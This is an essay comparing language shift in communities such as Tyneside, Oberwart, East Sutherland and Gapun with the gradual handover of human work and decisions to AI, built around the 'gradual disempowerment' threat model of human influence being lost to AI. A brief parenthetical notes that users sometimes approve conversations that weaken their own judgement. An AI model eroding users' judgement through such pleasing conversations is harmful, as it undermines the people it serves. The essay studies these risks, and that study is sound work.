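# Gradual Voluntary Handover of Human Roles to AI, Compared with Language Shift

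## Language shift and the gradual handover of human roles

Language shift is the process in which a community replaces its own language with another, usually over a few generations. It can happen without anyone dying or moving away, and the people who give the language up often say that they value it. Since early 2025, some researchers who study the risks of AI have described a broadly similar process, in which people hand work and decisions to AI systems step by step, each time for a sensible reason, and end up with little influence over the economy, culture and government. This handover is recent, and its later stages are still guesswork. Linguists have studied language shift in many communities, including some where it is complete, so it is worth asking how much their findings can teach us about the handover to AI.

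### Three generations in one house

*Language Choice and Language Shift in a Chinese Community in Britain* (Li, 1992) reports which languages 58 people in ten Chinese families on Tyneside, in north-east England, spoke to different people around 1990. One household had a grandmother, two parents and three children aged 9 to 14. The grandmother spoke Chinese to everyone. The parents spoke Chinese to her, to each other and to other adults, but mixed Chinese and English with their children. The children spoke Chinese to their grandmother and both languages to their parents and each other. They spoke only English to people their own age outside the family.

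The other families were much the same. All seven grandmothers used only Chinese, no parent used only English with anybody, and ten of the 27 children used only English with their peers. Li concluded that the community was moving from Chinese alone to a bilingualism dominated by English within three generations. But all ten of those children were 18 or younger, while the eight who were 19 or older used both languages with their peers. It is impossible to tell from observations in a single period whether the younger children would use more Chinese as they got older or would never speak as much of it as the older ones did.

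Language shift had gone further in a family that the linguist Cassie Smith Christmas studied on the Isle of Skye, in Scotland. *Being socialised into language shift* describes how the children's mother and paternal grandmother made a policy of speaking Gaelic to them, while their father and his brother and sister spoke only English among themselves. The children also went to a school that taught in Gaelic, but they still did not speak much of it. Smith Christmas spent eight years studying why, according to *A Child Eye's View of Language Revitalisation*, in Bella Caledonia.

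Some people are further along still and only understand the family language. In *Grammar without speech production*, Sherkina-Lieber, Perez-Leroux and Johns (2011) tested such "receptive bilinguals" among the Inuit of Labrador, in eastern Canada, who understand Inuttitut but say little or nothing in it. They knew a good deal of its grammar. When asked to judge sentences, they noticed many errors, especially when the parts of a word were in the wrong order, though they did less well than fluent speakers and often overlooked a missing case ending. Linguists use the related term "semi-speaker" for a person who understands a declining language well but speaks it imperfectly. Neither is well placed to pass the language on by talking to a child.

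Linguists call that handing on intergenerational transmission, the passing of a language, or any skill, from those who have it to the next generation through daily use. It takes effort once a child has an alternative. Li recorded a mother on Tyneside offering her twelve-year-old daughter fried rice, in Chinese. The girl kept silent, and when her mother asked again, she answered in English that she would have some shrimps. The mother repeated the offer in Chinese, and the girl gave in and answered in Chinese. Li explains the outcome by the authority that age and generation give a Chinese parent. That authority has little effect on the language children use on the playground.

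The table and the playground are different domains. A domain is a setting, such as home, school, church or work, in which one language is the normal choice. In an older questionnaire study that Li reviews, Puerto Ricans in New York used Spanish with family and friends and English in religion, education and employment. Li found that the person addressed mattered more than the place or the topic, which complicates the idea of domains. The Tyneside grandmothers knew only Chinese, so everyone who wanted to talk to them had to speak it, but that reason for speaking Chinese ends when they die.

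Two languages can share a community for centuries if each keeps its own domains. The linguist Charles Ferguson named this stable division diglossia in 1959. One of his examples was German-speaking Switzerland, where people use standard German for sermons and lectures and Swiss German for conversation at home. When both languages serve the same purposes, the one the wider society supports tends to replace the other. Joshua Fishman, who helped found the study of language shift, wrote in 1967 that bilingualism without diglossia "tends to be transitional" (quoted in *Diglossia and Language Shift*). How much this account explains is debatable. Li points out that Ferguson never said why diglossia should be stable, and other critics object that he treated the division as natural and did not ask who had imposed it.

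A language's status, or prestige, is the social and economic advantage that people believe it brings, and it comes in large part from the support of the wider society. On Tyneside, for example, English was the language of school and of most jobs outside the catering trade, in which many Chinese immigrants worked. The belief matters as much as the advantage because parents who choose a language for a small child have to guess which one will be useful twenty years later.

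A language can disappear because its speakers die in an epidemic or a massacre, but in a language shift the community lives on and may prosper. Shift also differs from one person forgetting a language through disuse, because a community can shift without anyone forgetting a word if each generation learns less than the last. Smakman and Smith-Christmas tested three generations of a Gaelic-speaking family on Skye on plurals, passives and tenses, found erosion in all of them, and took this as a sign of weak transmission. Li's figures on length of residence fit this pattern. The group that had been in Britain longest, 33 years on average, still spoke mostly Chinese. The two groups that used the most English had been born in Britain, so their average residence of less than 14 years was also their average age.

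Language shift can reverse, at least within a single family. In *Turning the Tide*, Li and Matthews (2022) followed a Chinese American family in which the parents took up Chinese again after their children were born, and passed it on. It is also unclear how voluntary language shift is. In *Inside Stories*, MacDonald (2015) used 45 interviews to ask why the Inuit of northern Labrador had stopped speaking a language that clearly mattered to them. The oldest people mentioned decisions made by their own communities, while the next generation blamed school, church and government.

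### The argument about AI

Delegation, in what follows, means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person would otherwise have done or made. Role handover is delegation so regular that people no longer expect a human to fill the role. The fullest account of where this might lead is by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared in January of that year. Gradual disempowerment is their name for the loss of human influence over economy, culture and state through many small replacements of people by AI. No machine has to seize power for it to happen. Their argument has six steps:

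1. Economies, cultures and states at present serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate human acts, such as voting and buying, and their dependence on human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
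5. The systems affect one another. Economic power buys influence over law, for instance, and law can then create more economic power, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. The likely result is that people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case cannot even secure their own survival.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Explicit control is the familiar mechanism, as when citizens vote a government out or customers stop buying. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work and participation. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated, whoever wins the election. An army that needs recruits has to consider, to some extent, what they will put up with. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because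 nobody has ever seen a large society without it. It also supports explicit control, because a customer without wages has little spending to withhold from a shop. The Tyneside grandmothers had a similar influence within their families, because their grandchildren had to speak Chinese to communicate with them.

Kulveit and colleagues list four economic incentives to replace human workers with AI, including competition, scale and a gap in regulation. A firm that keeps slower or more expensive human staff loses business to one that does not. A human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, while a company can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing. Employing a person also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while using an AI system brings few such costs.

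The last incentive is anticipatory disinvestment, which is when people stop building human skills because they expect AI to make those skills worthless. A student might avoid a profession, an employer might cut a training programme, or a government might spend less on teaching a subject. A few years later there are fewer capable people, so the AI system looks better by comparison and the expectation can come true. This incentive most resembles language shift. Parents who stop speaking Gaelic to a baby because they expect English to matter more also help to make English matter more. In both cases people act before the predicted change has happened, and their decisions can do harm even if the prediction was wrong.

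How bad the result would be depends on whether the disempowerment is relative or absolute. People are relatively disempowered if their share of wealth and influence shrinks while their living standards stay the same or even rise, and absolutely disempowered if they can no longer reliably get what they need. Language shift is evidence about relative disempowerment at most. The grandchildren on Tyneside may well have ended up richer than their grandparents, though Chinese had a smaller place in their lives. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to this subject when they describe the Indigenous cultures of North America as thriving and yet marginalised.

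This argument rests on incentives, and the process it describes has not run its course anywhere, which is a reason to look for older cases. In a May 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, Raymond Douglas, the paper's second author, names several historical parallels he would like somebody to study: Japan before and after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the rule of the East India Company in India, the largely bloodless decline of the aristocracy in countries such as Britain, and Norway, which has great oil wealth but has not come to live off it and neglect its taxpayers. He adds the printing press, the internet and recommendation algorithms. He does not list language shift, though he expects that there are other good cases he has not thought of.

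It would fill a gap there. Douglas's historical cases concern whole states and ruling classes. Language shift happens in kitchens, and linguists can watch it one conversation at a time. It also bears on a complaint that Douglas makes in the same post, that readers take the paper to be about competition and little else. The child on Tyneside who speaks English to a friend is not trying to outcompete anybody. (He also lists objections to the whole argument, among them that total wealth may grow faster than the human share of it shrinks.)

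### Which part matches which

A comparison of this kind is only as good as its pairings, and some of them are shaky from the start.

| In language shift | In the handover to AI | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker of the declining language | Human worker who does the task unaided | Fair |
| The other language | AI | Doubtful, the weakest pair |
| Status of a language | Relative performance or pay | Doubtful in part: status rests on belief, performance can be measured |
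| Domain (home, school, work) | Type of task | Fair, though the person addressed may matter more than the setting |
| Diglossia | Stable division of tasks between people and AI | Open: nobody knows whether such a division would last |
| Child learner | Junior in a profession | Doubtful: an employer has to hire and pay the junior |
| Person who understands but does not speak | Person who can judge the work but not do it | Plausible, untested |
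| Revival programme | Protected human practice | Fair in aim, unclear in method |

Pairing "the other language" with "AI" is problematic because other people speak the other language. A child who turns from Chinese to English joins a larger community, with its friendships, jobs and elections, and can gain influence by doing so. If every Chinese-speaking family on Tyneside switched to English, people would still run Tyneside. An AI system does the work itself, and delegating to it does not make someone part of a larger community. AI systems also improve from year to year in a way that English does not. Language shift may therefore help explain how people give up a practice they value and how hard it is to recover, but who holds power afterwards is a separate question.

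The comparison between children learning a language and juniors learning a profession has a different weakness. Children pick up the language spoken around them without anyone deciding to train them. A junior lawyer or programmer learns on the job only if a firm pays for work that an AI system might do more cheaply. A budget decision could therefore stop a profession from passing on its skills much faster than families stop passing on a language. The comparison does help distinguish two kinds of loss. Deskilling happens when a person loses the ability to do a task unaided through lack of practice, and it corresponds to forgetting a language. A profession that takes on no juniors is closer to language shift, because it can die out even if all its members keep their skills.

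Two questions remain once the terms are matched. The first is which of the mechanisms that linguists have found in language shift also operate when people delegate to AI. The candidates are economic pressure, prestige, failed transmission to children, tipping points (levels of use or skill below which decline reinforces itself) and the effects of revival programmes. The second is where the comparison fails, so that a lesson from Gaelic or Inuttitut would mislead.

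## Fieldwork in communities that changed language

A researcher who lives in a community for months can hear which language people use, ask them why, and notice when their answers do not match what they do. Three especially influential studies of this kind took place in an Austrian town, a few Scottish fishing villages and a village in the rainforest of Papua New Guinea.

### Hungarian and German in Oberwart

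Oberwart lies in eastern Austria, in a province that belonged to Hungary until 1921. Hungarian speakers had lived there among German-speaking villages since the 1500s, and they commonly came to speak both languages. After the Second World War the town grew and German speakers moved in to work in trade and administration, leaving the bilingual families as about a quarter of the population. By 1972 only about a third of these families still lived entirely from peasant farming.

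For *Peasant Men Can't Get Wives* (1978), Gal did fieldwork in Oberwart, Austria, in 1974. She asked 32 people bilingual in Hungarian and German, 18 women and 14 men, which language they used with each of eleven partners: God, grandparents, black-market customers, parents, friends, siblings, spouse, children, officials, grandchildren and doctors. The human partners all spoke both languages, so nobody needed German to be understood. Gal also listened to conversations, and the language people used matched their answers in an average of 86% of cases for men and 90% for women.

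The partners fell into a single order, with God and the grandparents at the Hungarian end and doctors at the German end. Grandchildren came near the German end, between officials and doctors. A person who spoke only German to one partner nearly always spoke only German to everyone closer to the German end. Linguists call this pattern an implicational scale, and about 95% of the answers fitted it. One girl of 14 used only Hungarian with one kind of partner, both languages with another, and German with the other five that applied to her. Two women aged 59 and 64 used Hungarian with all eleven, including doctors.

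Gal inferred from this that, with each kind of conversation partner, speakers use only Hungarian at first, then both languages, then only German. The inference assumes that the young people of 1974 show how the town will speak in the future, the same assumption that made Li's Tyneside figures hard to interpret. Gal had more evidence, because earlier descriptions of the town allowed her to rule out that people return to Hungarian as they age.

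She also recorded everyone her informants spoke to over about a week, and counted how many of these contacts lived in households with pigs or cows, which was the local definition of a peasant. People with more peasant contacts used more Hungarian. A person's contacts usually predicted their language choice better than their own occupation did. The exception was the youngest women, aged 14 to 34. Those with many peasant contacts used Hungarian as rarely as those with few, whereas young men with many peasant contacts still used it a good deal.

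Gal's explanation is that young women had more reason than young men to want to leave farming. A peasant farmer had his independence and, by then, a tractor. His wife milked, fed pigs, hoed and dug potatoes, then did the housework, often under the eye of her mother-in-law. Families bought the machines that saved men's work first. No family built a silo before it had bought a combine harvester, though a silo would have spared the wife from growing root crops for the cattle. A factory worker's wife looked after a house and a kitchen garden, and got a washing machine early. German was the language of wage work, so a young woman who spoke it was presenting herself as someone who would not become a peasant's wife.

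The town's marriage register supports this. Between 1911 and 1940, 87% of bilingual peasant men's marriages were to women from their own community. The figure fell to 54% for 1941 to 1960 and to zero for 1961 to 1972. Among all bilingual people, 32% of marriages in that last period were still within the community. The peasant men who married in that period found wives in nearby villages where people spoke only German. The children of such couples rarely learned Hungarian, so the men who used Hungarian most were the least likely to have children who spoke it.

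Gal chose her small sample to cover the whole range of ages and contacts rather than to represent the town, so it includes old people who had never farmed much and young people who farmed a lot. She divided 14 men by three age groups and two kinds of network, which left an average of only two or three men in each combination. The finding about the youngest women also depends on a handful of people. The register is better evidence because it covers the whole town, but it records marriages, and their link to language is Gal's interpretation.

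### The Gaelic of the East Sutherland fishing families

The linguist Nancy Dorian first visited Embo, Brora and Golspie, on the north-east coast of Scotland, in the 1960s. She found more than 200 Gaelic speakers there, which surprised Celtic scholars, according to gaelic.co's *Nancy Dorian’s “Greatest Hits”*. The speakers came from fishing families, who lived in their own part of the village and married one another. Their neighbours looked down on them and had come to recognise them partly by their Gaelic. In a 1987 passage that opens *Introduction Gaelic in Contemporary Scotland*, Dorian describes constantly visiting or living in the district for fifteen years.

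Despite the stigma, the families kept Gaelic for generations alongside a more powerful language while they remained a separate group, working together and speaking Gaelic at home. As fishing declined, younger people found other work and could marry outside the group. Speaking Gaelic then identified them with a group they now had a chance to leave, and parents turned to English with their children. Dorian called this sudden change, after long stability under pressure, a "tip". She used the word as a description, without the exact thresholds that mathematicians later attached to it.

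Dorian also coined the term "semi-speaker" for someone who still speaks a language, but not fluently. Traditional dialect researchers looked for fluent old men who had never left the countryside. Dorian included younger and less fluent people, which let her see how the language changed from one generation to the next. Semi-speakers complicate the idea that the young had simply rejected Gaelic, since someone who wanted to be rid of it would have had no reason to keep speaking it badly. They also make a count of speakers misleading, because a village may have many people who can take part in a Gaelic conversation and hardly any who will raise a child in the language.

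Most families had already stopped passing Gaelic on when Dorian arrived, so she had to reconstruct their reasons from decades-old memories. The group was also unusually segregated, and a less isolated minority might have lost its language more gradually. Still, she followed the same villages long enough to see how the shift ended. Dorian (2012) wrote that the fisherfolk dialects of this coast would never again be anyone's everyday mother tongue.

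### Taiap and Tok Pisin in Gapun

Gapun is a village about ten kilometres from the north coast of Papua New Guinea, two hours' journey from its nearest neighbour. When the anthropologist Don Kulick lived there in 1986 and 1987, it had roughly a hundred inhabitants and its own language, Taiap (also spelled Tayap). In *Language Shift as Cultural Reproduction* (1992), he counts 89 fluent speakers. No children under ten used Taiap in conversation. They spoke Tok Pisin, now the country's most widely spoken language. Plantation workers from many language groups created it in the late 1800s, and it has a largely English vocabulary and a Melanesian grammar.

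The usual explanations for language shift did not fit Gapun. The villagers grew, hunted and gathered their own food, and earned only a little money from coffee and copra. Only five people had moved away, all to live with a spouse. In ten of the sixteen married couples, both partners had grown up in Gapun speaking Taiap. Dorian had compared East Sutherland with the Old Order Amish in the United States and concluded that people keep their home language so long as they have "lived, worked, and married among themselves". Kulick points out that the people of Gapun mostly did, but their children still stopped speaking Taiap.

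Nobody in the village spoke badly of Taiap. Parents said they wanted their children to learn it and could not understand why they weren't. They concluded that the children had chosen not to. The idea that a three-year-old could decide against a language was less strange in Gapun than it would be elsewhere, because villagers believe that babies are born wilful. They call this side of a person *hed*, and they hear a two-month-old's noises as Taiap for "I'm getting out of here".

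Kulick saw that the adults had changed how they spoke to children. In a passage from his book *A Death in the Rainforest* (2019), reprinted in Far Outliers' *The First Casualty of Tok Pisin* (2021), he traces the change back to white overseers who gave village men orders in Tok Pisin. The men came home and did the same to their sons, nephews and wives. Once the women spoke Tok Pisin too, they used it more and more to tell their children to fetch firewood or climb a tree for betel nut. Adults in Gapun do not converse much with small children and do not think that toddlers learn by being taught, so these orders mattered more than they would have in a talkative household.

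Kulick explains the appeal of Tok Pisin partly through a second side of the person, *save*, which means knowledge and consideration for others. Two men brought Tok Pisin back from a plantation near Rabaul around the start of the First World War, and for nearly thirty years it was a language of men. Men showed their *save* by giving speeches in the men's house, increasingly in Tok Pisin, which later also became the language of the Catholic mission. The loudest public use of Taiap was the *kros*, a tirade of insults that an angry woman shouted from inside her house. Villagers thus came to connect Tok Pisin with good sense and the modern world, and Taiap with temper and the past, without ever deciding that Taiap was worth less.

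This theory is attractive but hard to test, because it depends on one man's reading of two local concepts and there is no second village for comparison. Kulick also influenced what he was studying. The villagers believed that Tok Pisin was the native language of white people, and some began to doubt it mainly because he kept telling them otherwise. The decline itself is clearer. About thirty years after his first visit, Taiap had about 45 speakers in a village that had grown to about 200, according to another extract from his book, published by Literary Hub as *Why Does a Language Die*.

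How much the villagers valued Taiap is also less certain than it seemed in 1992. *They don't see a problem* (Dobrin and Kulick, 2026) describes widespread indifference to language loss in Papua New Guinea. When Kulick brought Gapun a dictionary of Taiap that had taken him thirty years, people paged through it dutifully and put it aside. *What's Left Unsaid When a Language Dies*, a SAPIENS review of Kulick's book, adds that the villagers themselves encouraged the use of Tok Pisin. Perhaps attitudes changed between the 1980s and the 2010s, or perhaps parents who said they wanted their children to speak Taiap had always meant only that they would be glad if it happened, and had no plan to bring it about.

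### How one change led to the next

In all three places the sequence began with work. Before the factories came, nearly everyone who spoke Hungarian in Oberwart was a peasant, so speaking it did not set anyone apart from their neighbours. Once people could leave farming for wage work, Hungarian came to mark those who had stayed behind. Young workers told Gal, in Hungarian, that only the old peasants spoke Hungarian. People from Gapun worked on distant plantations and brought home a language that villagers associated with wealth and power. East Sutherland was slightly different because Gaelic had carried a stigma for generations, but the chance to escape it was new.

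In both Oberwart and Gapun, the people who moved to the new language first had more to gain from it than those around them. In Oberwart they were young women leaving a life that offered them little. In Gapun they were men, because men travelled, and a returning labourer could impress his relatives with what he had learned. Neither sex, then, is naturally the first to change.

The old language gave way in one setting after another. In Gapun, the villagers first lost their neighbours' languages. Old people whom Kulick met in the 1980s spoke two of these and understood one or two more, but the generation born after the war hardly learned them because they could use Tok Pisin instead. Tok Pisin then replaced the villagers' own language, Taiap, in men's house speeches, and later in orders to children. At any point, the arrangement could have looked like stable diglossia. A visitor in 1945 might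 have reported that men used Tok Pisin with the outside world and everyone used Taiap at home, and could not have known that this would change.

The last step was a change in how adults spoke to children. Parents in Gapun did not decide to drop Taiap or notice that they were doing so. Parents in Oberwart were more deliberate. They boasted that Hungarian did not "cut into" their children's German, so they had at least decided that good German came first. The shift did not require either group to want the old language to disappear.

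### Why people abandon what they value

One reason is that each household must make its own effort to keep a language, while everyone shares the benefit. In a hypothetical community of twenty families who all like their old language, raising a child in it takes a family 5 units of effort, because the child keeps answering in the other language and the parents worry about school. The family gets 1 unit of private satisfaction, and all twenty families, including this one, gain half a unit each from having another person to talk to. The child's fluency is therefore worth 11 units to the community, but only 1.5 to the family that puts in the 5 units of effort. If all the families act in their own interest, they will all stop, even though each would be better off if they all continued.

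The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. Let *c* be the burden on a family of keeping the language, *b* its private benefit, and *s* the benefit to each of *n* families. A family considering only its own interest keeps the language if *b* + *s* is greater than *c*, while the community gains if *b* + *ns* is greater than *c*. When *c* is between *b* + *s* and *b* + *ns*, people can sincerely value the language and still give it up.

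The linguist Salikoko Mufwene (2016), in *A cost-and-benefit approach to language loss*, treats a language as a tool that people keep up as long as they have a use for it. They learn a new language because work or trade requires it, and usually intend to remain bilingual. But they then have fewer occasions to use the old one and become less fluent in it. Nobody plans the loss, and most people notice it only when it is too late to do much about it. Mufwene thinks economic pressure explains more than prestige does. The Norman rulers of England eventually took up English, which had less prestige than their French, while Jamaican Creole has survived despite its low standing. People have a strong reason to change their language if they can compete for jobs in the dominant economy, but little reason if they are shut out of it.

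East Sutherland fits this account well. The families kept Gaelic while they lived apart, even though it was despised, and lost it once they could join everyone else. If stigma alone had been enough to make them stop speaking it, they would have done so much earlier.

Oberwart also fits Mufwene's account if one weighs the advantages and disadvantages for each person separately. Young men and young women lived in the same town with the same factories, but farming offered them very different lives. The account less easily explains why a young woman would speak German to a bilingual friend, which earned her nothing. Mufwene would reply that people use the dominant language at home because it keeps them fluent for work. That may be part of it, but Gal's evidence suggests that these women also cared about what other people would infer about them from their German. In Oberwart, German was the language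 of both wage work and prestige, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Gapun is the difficult case for Mufwene's argument that small groups living from subsistence farming at the edge of the world economy feel little pressure to change. He gives the mountainous interior of Papua New Guinea as an example. Gapun is in the lowlands but otherwise matches his description, and its children still stopped speaking Taiap. One defence of the theory is that the economic pressure was real and came early, when the men who went to the plantations had to learn Tok Pisin to follow orders. The habit then spread through a village that had no such need. A weaker defence is that the villagers expected enormous benefits, since many believed that the Second Coming would bring them factories, money and white skin, and that Tok Pisin was a way to get all this. But if any hope counts as a benefit, it is difficult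 to say what evidence could contradict the theory.

The idea that households weigh effort against benefits does not fit Gapun well either, because parents there did not think any effort was necessary for their children to learn Taiap. Earlier generations of children had picked the language up without anyone deliberately teaching it. People can therefore abandon something they value because keeping it takes too much effort, or because they do not realise that its survival depends on what they do.

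Fieldwork is well suited to finding such differences in motive and to establishing the order of events. It cannot show how common any of these patterns is, because researchers tend to go where a language is in trouble, and communities that keep their language get less attention. Finding out how common the patterns are requires measured rates of transmission across whole populations. Fieldwork also provides little evidence about what would have happened otherwise, for instance whether Oberwart would have kept its Hungarian without the factories. Dorian tried to address this kind of question through a comparison with the Amish, but the case of Gapun is a reason to be careful with the answer.

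### What to expect if AI follows the same course

If the handover of roles to AI resembles language shift, it should go task by task, in roughly the same order for different people. Gal's method could test this almost unchanged: list kinds of work, ask people which they do alone, which they do with AI and which they leave to it, and see whether a single order fits nearly everyone. Most tasks should be done with AI before they are left to it. In Oberwart, the choice of language depended more on whom people were speaking to than on where they were, so the order of handover may depend on who receives the work as well as on what the work is. If people handed over tasks in no common order, or all at once, this part of the comparison would fail.

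The first people to change should be those with the most to gain and the least status to lose. They need not be the least skilled, since Oberwart's young women could speak Hungarian perfectly well. In a profession, newcomers and people in badly rewarded positions would probably delegate to AI early, while those whose rank depends on the old skill would hold out, as the young men with enough land did. Nobody might then want to learn from the holdouts, much as nobody local would marry the peasants.

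Finally, if the handover resembles the shift in Gapun, we would expect people to keep praising the human skill while using it less, and older practitioners to say that the young have chosen not to learn it. Surveys of what people value would then be a poor guide to what is happening. Watching small requests would be more useful, since orders to fetch firewood did more to change the language of Gapun's children than anyone's opinion of Taiap. In an office, the counterpart is the minor job that a senior used to give a junior, such as looking something up or writing a first draft. If seniors give those jobs to an AI system but still say that juniors ought to learn the craft, they are doing what the parents in Gapun did. If they lose respect for the skill before they stop practising it, Oberwart is the closer parallel.

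## Historical records and surveys on how free the choice was

The parents in Oberwart and Gapun changed how they spoke to their children without anyone ordering them to. Elsewhere, teachers beat children for speaking their home language, and governments moved communities off their land. If most language shift resulted from such coercion, it would be a poor guide to what people do when AI is merely cheaper or more convenient.

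### Five kinds of pressure

The cases can be sorted by how much pressure people were under.

| Pressure | What it means | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Authorities take away people's land, homes or children | Removals and boarding schools for Native Americans |
| Punishment | A teacher or official beats or shames people for speaking | Some Welsh schools, and French schools in Brittany and the south |
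| Exclusion from jobs | People without the new language cannot get ordinary work | Native Americans looking for work off the reservation, and many immigrants to the United States |
| Incentive | People with the new language earn more, and the others lose nothing | Immigrants who could live within their own community but did better outside it |
| Free preference | Nothing much depends on the choice | Perhaps two bilingual friends chatting |

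Force and punishment target the old language itself. Exclusion and incentives only give people a reason to learn the new one, so there must be another reason they stop using the old one.

The record of force is clearest for Native Americans. Leonard (2023), a linguist and citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, describes what happened to the Miami in *Refusing “Endangered Languages” Narratives*. Treaties had promised them their lands in and around Indiana for ever. In 1846 US agents forced many families to move to Kansas, and in the late 1860s a second removal took some of them to what is now Oklahoma. Federal boarding schools then separated children from their families, forbade their languages and physically punished those who used them. An elder from another community, Warm Springs, remembered growing up believing that speaking the language was "something very bad". By the 1960s hardly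 anyone used the Miami language, though the community has since revived it from written records.

Welsh is a more complicated case. *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (Davis, 2026), a survey by a computer scientist who disclaims expertise in the subject, lists Welsh with Native American languages and Kurdish as languages whose use a stronger group banned and brutally punished. Some nineteenth-century Welsh schools did hang a piece of wood, the "Welsh Not", around the neck of a child caught speaking Welsh. The child passed it to the next offender, and the teacher often beat whoever had it at the end of the day. But no law required this. Individual schools adopted the practice, in some cases with the approval of parents who wanted their children to learn English. Government commissioners who reported on Welsh schools in 1847 had a low opinion of the language but still criticised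 the device. The state applied milder pressure through funding. From the 1860s it paid schools according to their pupils' results in reading, writing and arithmetic, in English, so a teacher gained nothing by spending time on Welsh.

In France the central government was more directly responsible. It made primary schooling compulsory in 1882, and school regulations made French the only language of the classroom. Teachers in Brittany and the Occitan-speaking south used tokens much like the Welsh Not. But many families kept raising their children in Breton until around the mid-twentieth century, so the school ban cannot fully explain the shift to French.

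Immigrants to the United States mostly gave up their languages under less pressure. Mufwene points out in *Language Endangerment* that Dutch, German, French and Italian lost ground there as everyday languages even before some Native American languages did. These were prestigious written languages in Europe, but English was the language of the colonial economy and administration. Immigrants did face some legal pressure, however. Several states restricted teaching in German around the First World War, and the Supreme Court struck down Nebraska's law only in 1923.

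Language shift therefore sometimes involves coercion. Some immigrant families switched to English largely by choice, while the Miami were forced to.

### The dispute over the contented speaker

Linguists have argued about what follows from this since 1992, when *Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992) urged them to act against the loss of languages. The phonetician Peter Ladefoged disagreed in *Another view of endangered languages* (1992). He wrote that Tanzania was striving for unity and saw the spread of Swahili as a major means to it, so it would be irresponsible to do anything that seemed to preserve tribalism. He also described a speaker of Dahalo, a small language in Kenya, whose teenage sons understood it but spoke only Swahili. The man smiled as he said this, and was proud that his sons had been to school. Ladefoged did not think it was a linguist's place to tell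 the man he was wrong.

Nancy Dorian, who had watched Gaelic disappear from the villages of East Sutherland, replied in the same journal in 1993. She argued that not intervening is also a political position, since the state already supports the national language. She also doubted that one generation's contentment could settle the matter. Parents who have suffered for speaking a despised language may be relieved that their children do not speak it, but later descendants, who never faced the stigma, may regret the loss.

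Both have a point. The Dahalo father knew his family's circumstances far better than any visiting linguist, but he was speaking for his sons and for grandchildren not yet born.

Tove Skutnabb-Kangas and Robert Phillipson went further than Dorian. Phillipson argues that English owes its dominance to unequal institutions, such as schools and aid programmes, which keep renewing its advantage. He calls this "linguistic imperialism". Skutnabb-Kangas coined "linguicism" for the ideas and structures that uphold "an unequal division of power and resources" between language groups. In their view, a parent who picks the English-language school is choosing among options that other people have set.

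This is often true, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a speaker's contentment only shows how well the ideology has worked, no testimony could count as evidence of a free choice. The theory also has trouble explaining Africa, where English, French and Portuguese have had official backing for generations. *Deprived, Endangered and Dying Languages* argues that many African languages are disadvantaged without being endangered, partly because their speakers are strongly loyal to them. Mufwene explains the difference by the type of colony. Europeans settled in North America and Australia and drew everyone into their economy, while in most of sub-Saharan Africa they extracted goods and changed local life much less.

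Mufwene largely sides with Ladefoged. He thinks linguists have counted what communities lost and neglected what they gained or hoped to gain. He even doubts that boarding schools were the main reason Native Americans took up English. Research by Terence Odlin, which he cites, attributes the spread of English in Ireland mostly to migrant workers who learned it on the job, and much less to schooling. By analogy, Native Americans would have needed English for work that the reservations could not offer, and keeping up their ancestral languages, which brought no income, would have become a burden.

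Leonard objects to this kind of account. Needing English for a job explains why people learned English but not why they stopped speaking Miami, since most of the world, including Native North America, has always been multilingual. Leonard also objects to saying that languages simply "disappear", because this leaves out whoever caused it. Leonard cites the Chickasaw linguist Jenny Davis, who compares language transmission to Newton's first law, in that parents keep passing a language to their children unless an outside force interferes.

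The evidence does not fully settle which account is right. Mufwene offers an analogy with Ireland but no figures on when or why Native American families stopped using their languages at home. Leonard's history and testimony establish that the coercion was real and severe, but they cannot show how much of the shift it caused compared with wages. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since Mufwene describes how people adapted to an economy and Leonard describes how they came to depend on it. The Miami, for example, came to depend on it after they involuntarily lost the land that would have let them live without English.

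### What would make the choice voluntary

Asking people afterwards whether they are content is not enough. Leonard quotes a Miami elder who went to boarding school in the early 1900s and said "it done the Indian children just a lot of good". She fondly remembered the apple pie on Sundays. She had also lost her language. Her satisfaction sounds much like that of the Dahalo father, although she had been under far more pressure. (Satisfaction is an unreliable sign with AI as well, since users sometimes approve of conversations that weaken their own judgement.)

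A better test is what would have happened if the person had refused. People give up a language or a way of working voluntarily if the consequences of keeping it would have been tolerable and they had a fair idea of what giving it up would lead to. It also matters whether they could have adopted the new one without giving up the old. A Miami child at boarding school had no such choice. A Welsh parent who paid for English lessons had some choice, but a child wearing the Welsh Not had none.

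"Tolerable" is vague, but philosophers who write about coercion use a more precise test, which compares a person's position after refusing a proposal with their position before it was made. The proposal is a threat if refusing leaves the person worse off, and a genuine offer if it doesn't. But an offer made to many people can become something like a threat to each of them.

Suppose ten translators each translate 10 pages a day at $20 a page, earning $200. An AI system lets anyone who uses it translate 20 pages. The first to adopt it earns $400, and the others still earn $200, so they can safely ignore it. Once nine have adopted it, the extra supply might push the price down to $11. The nine then earn $220 each, only slightly more than when they began, while the last translator, who works exactly as before, earns $110. Nobody has threatened this translator, but refusing now means earning half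 as much as the others. Something similar happens to the last speakers of a language, who lose people to talk to without changing anything themselves.

Workers have less freedom than speakers in one respect. A bilingual person can use one language at home and another in the office, but a worker on a deadline will rarely write the same report twice, once with AI and once without.

### Pressure to use AI at work

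Some employers attach consequences to refusing to use AI, though they do not force anyone to use it in the way that the boarding schools forced children to speak English. Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, reports that managers at the cybersecurity company Mimecast now take AI into account in performance reviews. Tim Seamans, the vice president in charge of its AI programme, said that employees who do not adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be rated as under-delivering. AI agents send managers regular reports on how much each employee uses AI and how efficiently. Bonuses depend partly on company-wide targets. These do not formally require AI, but Seamans called them "almost unachievable" unless people rethink their work around it.

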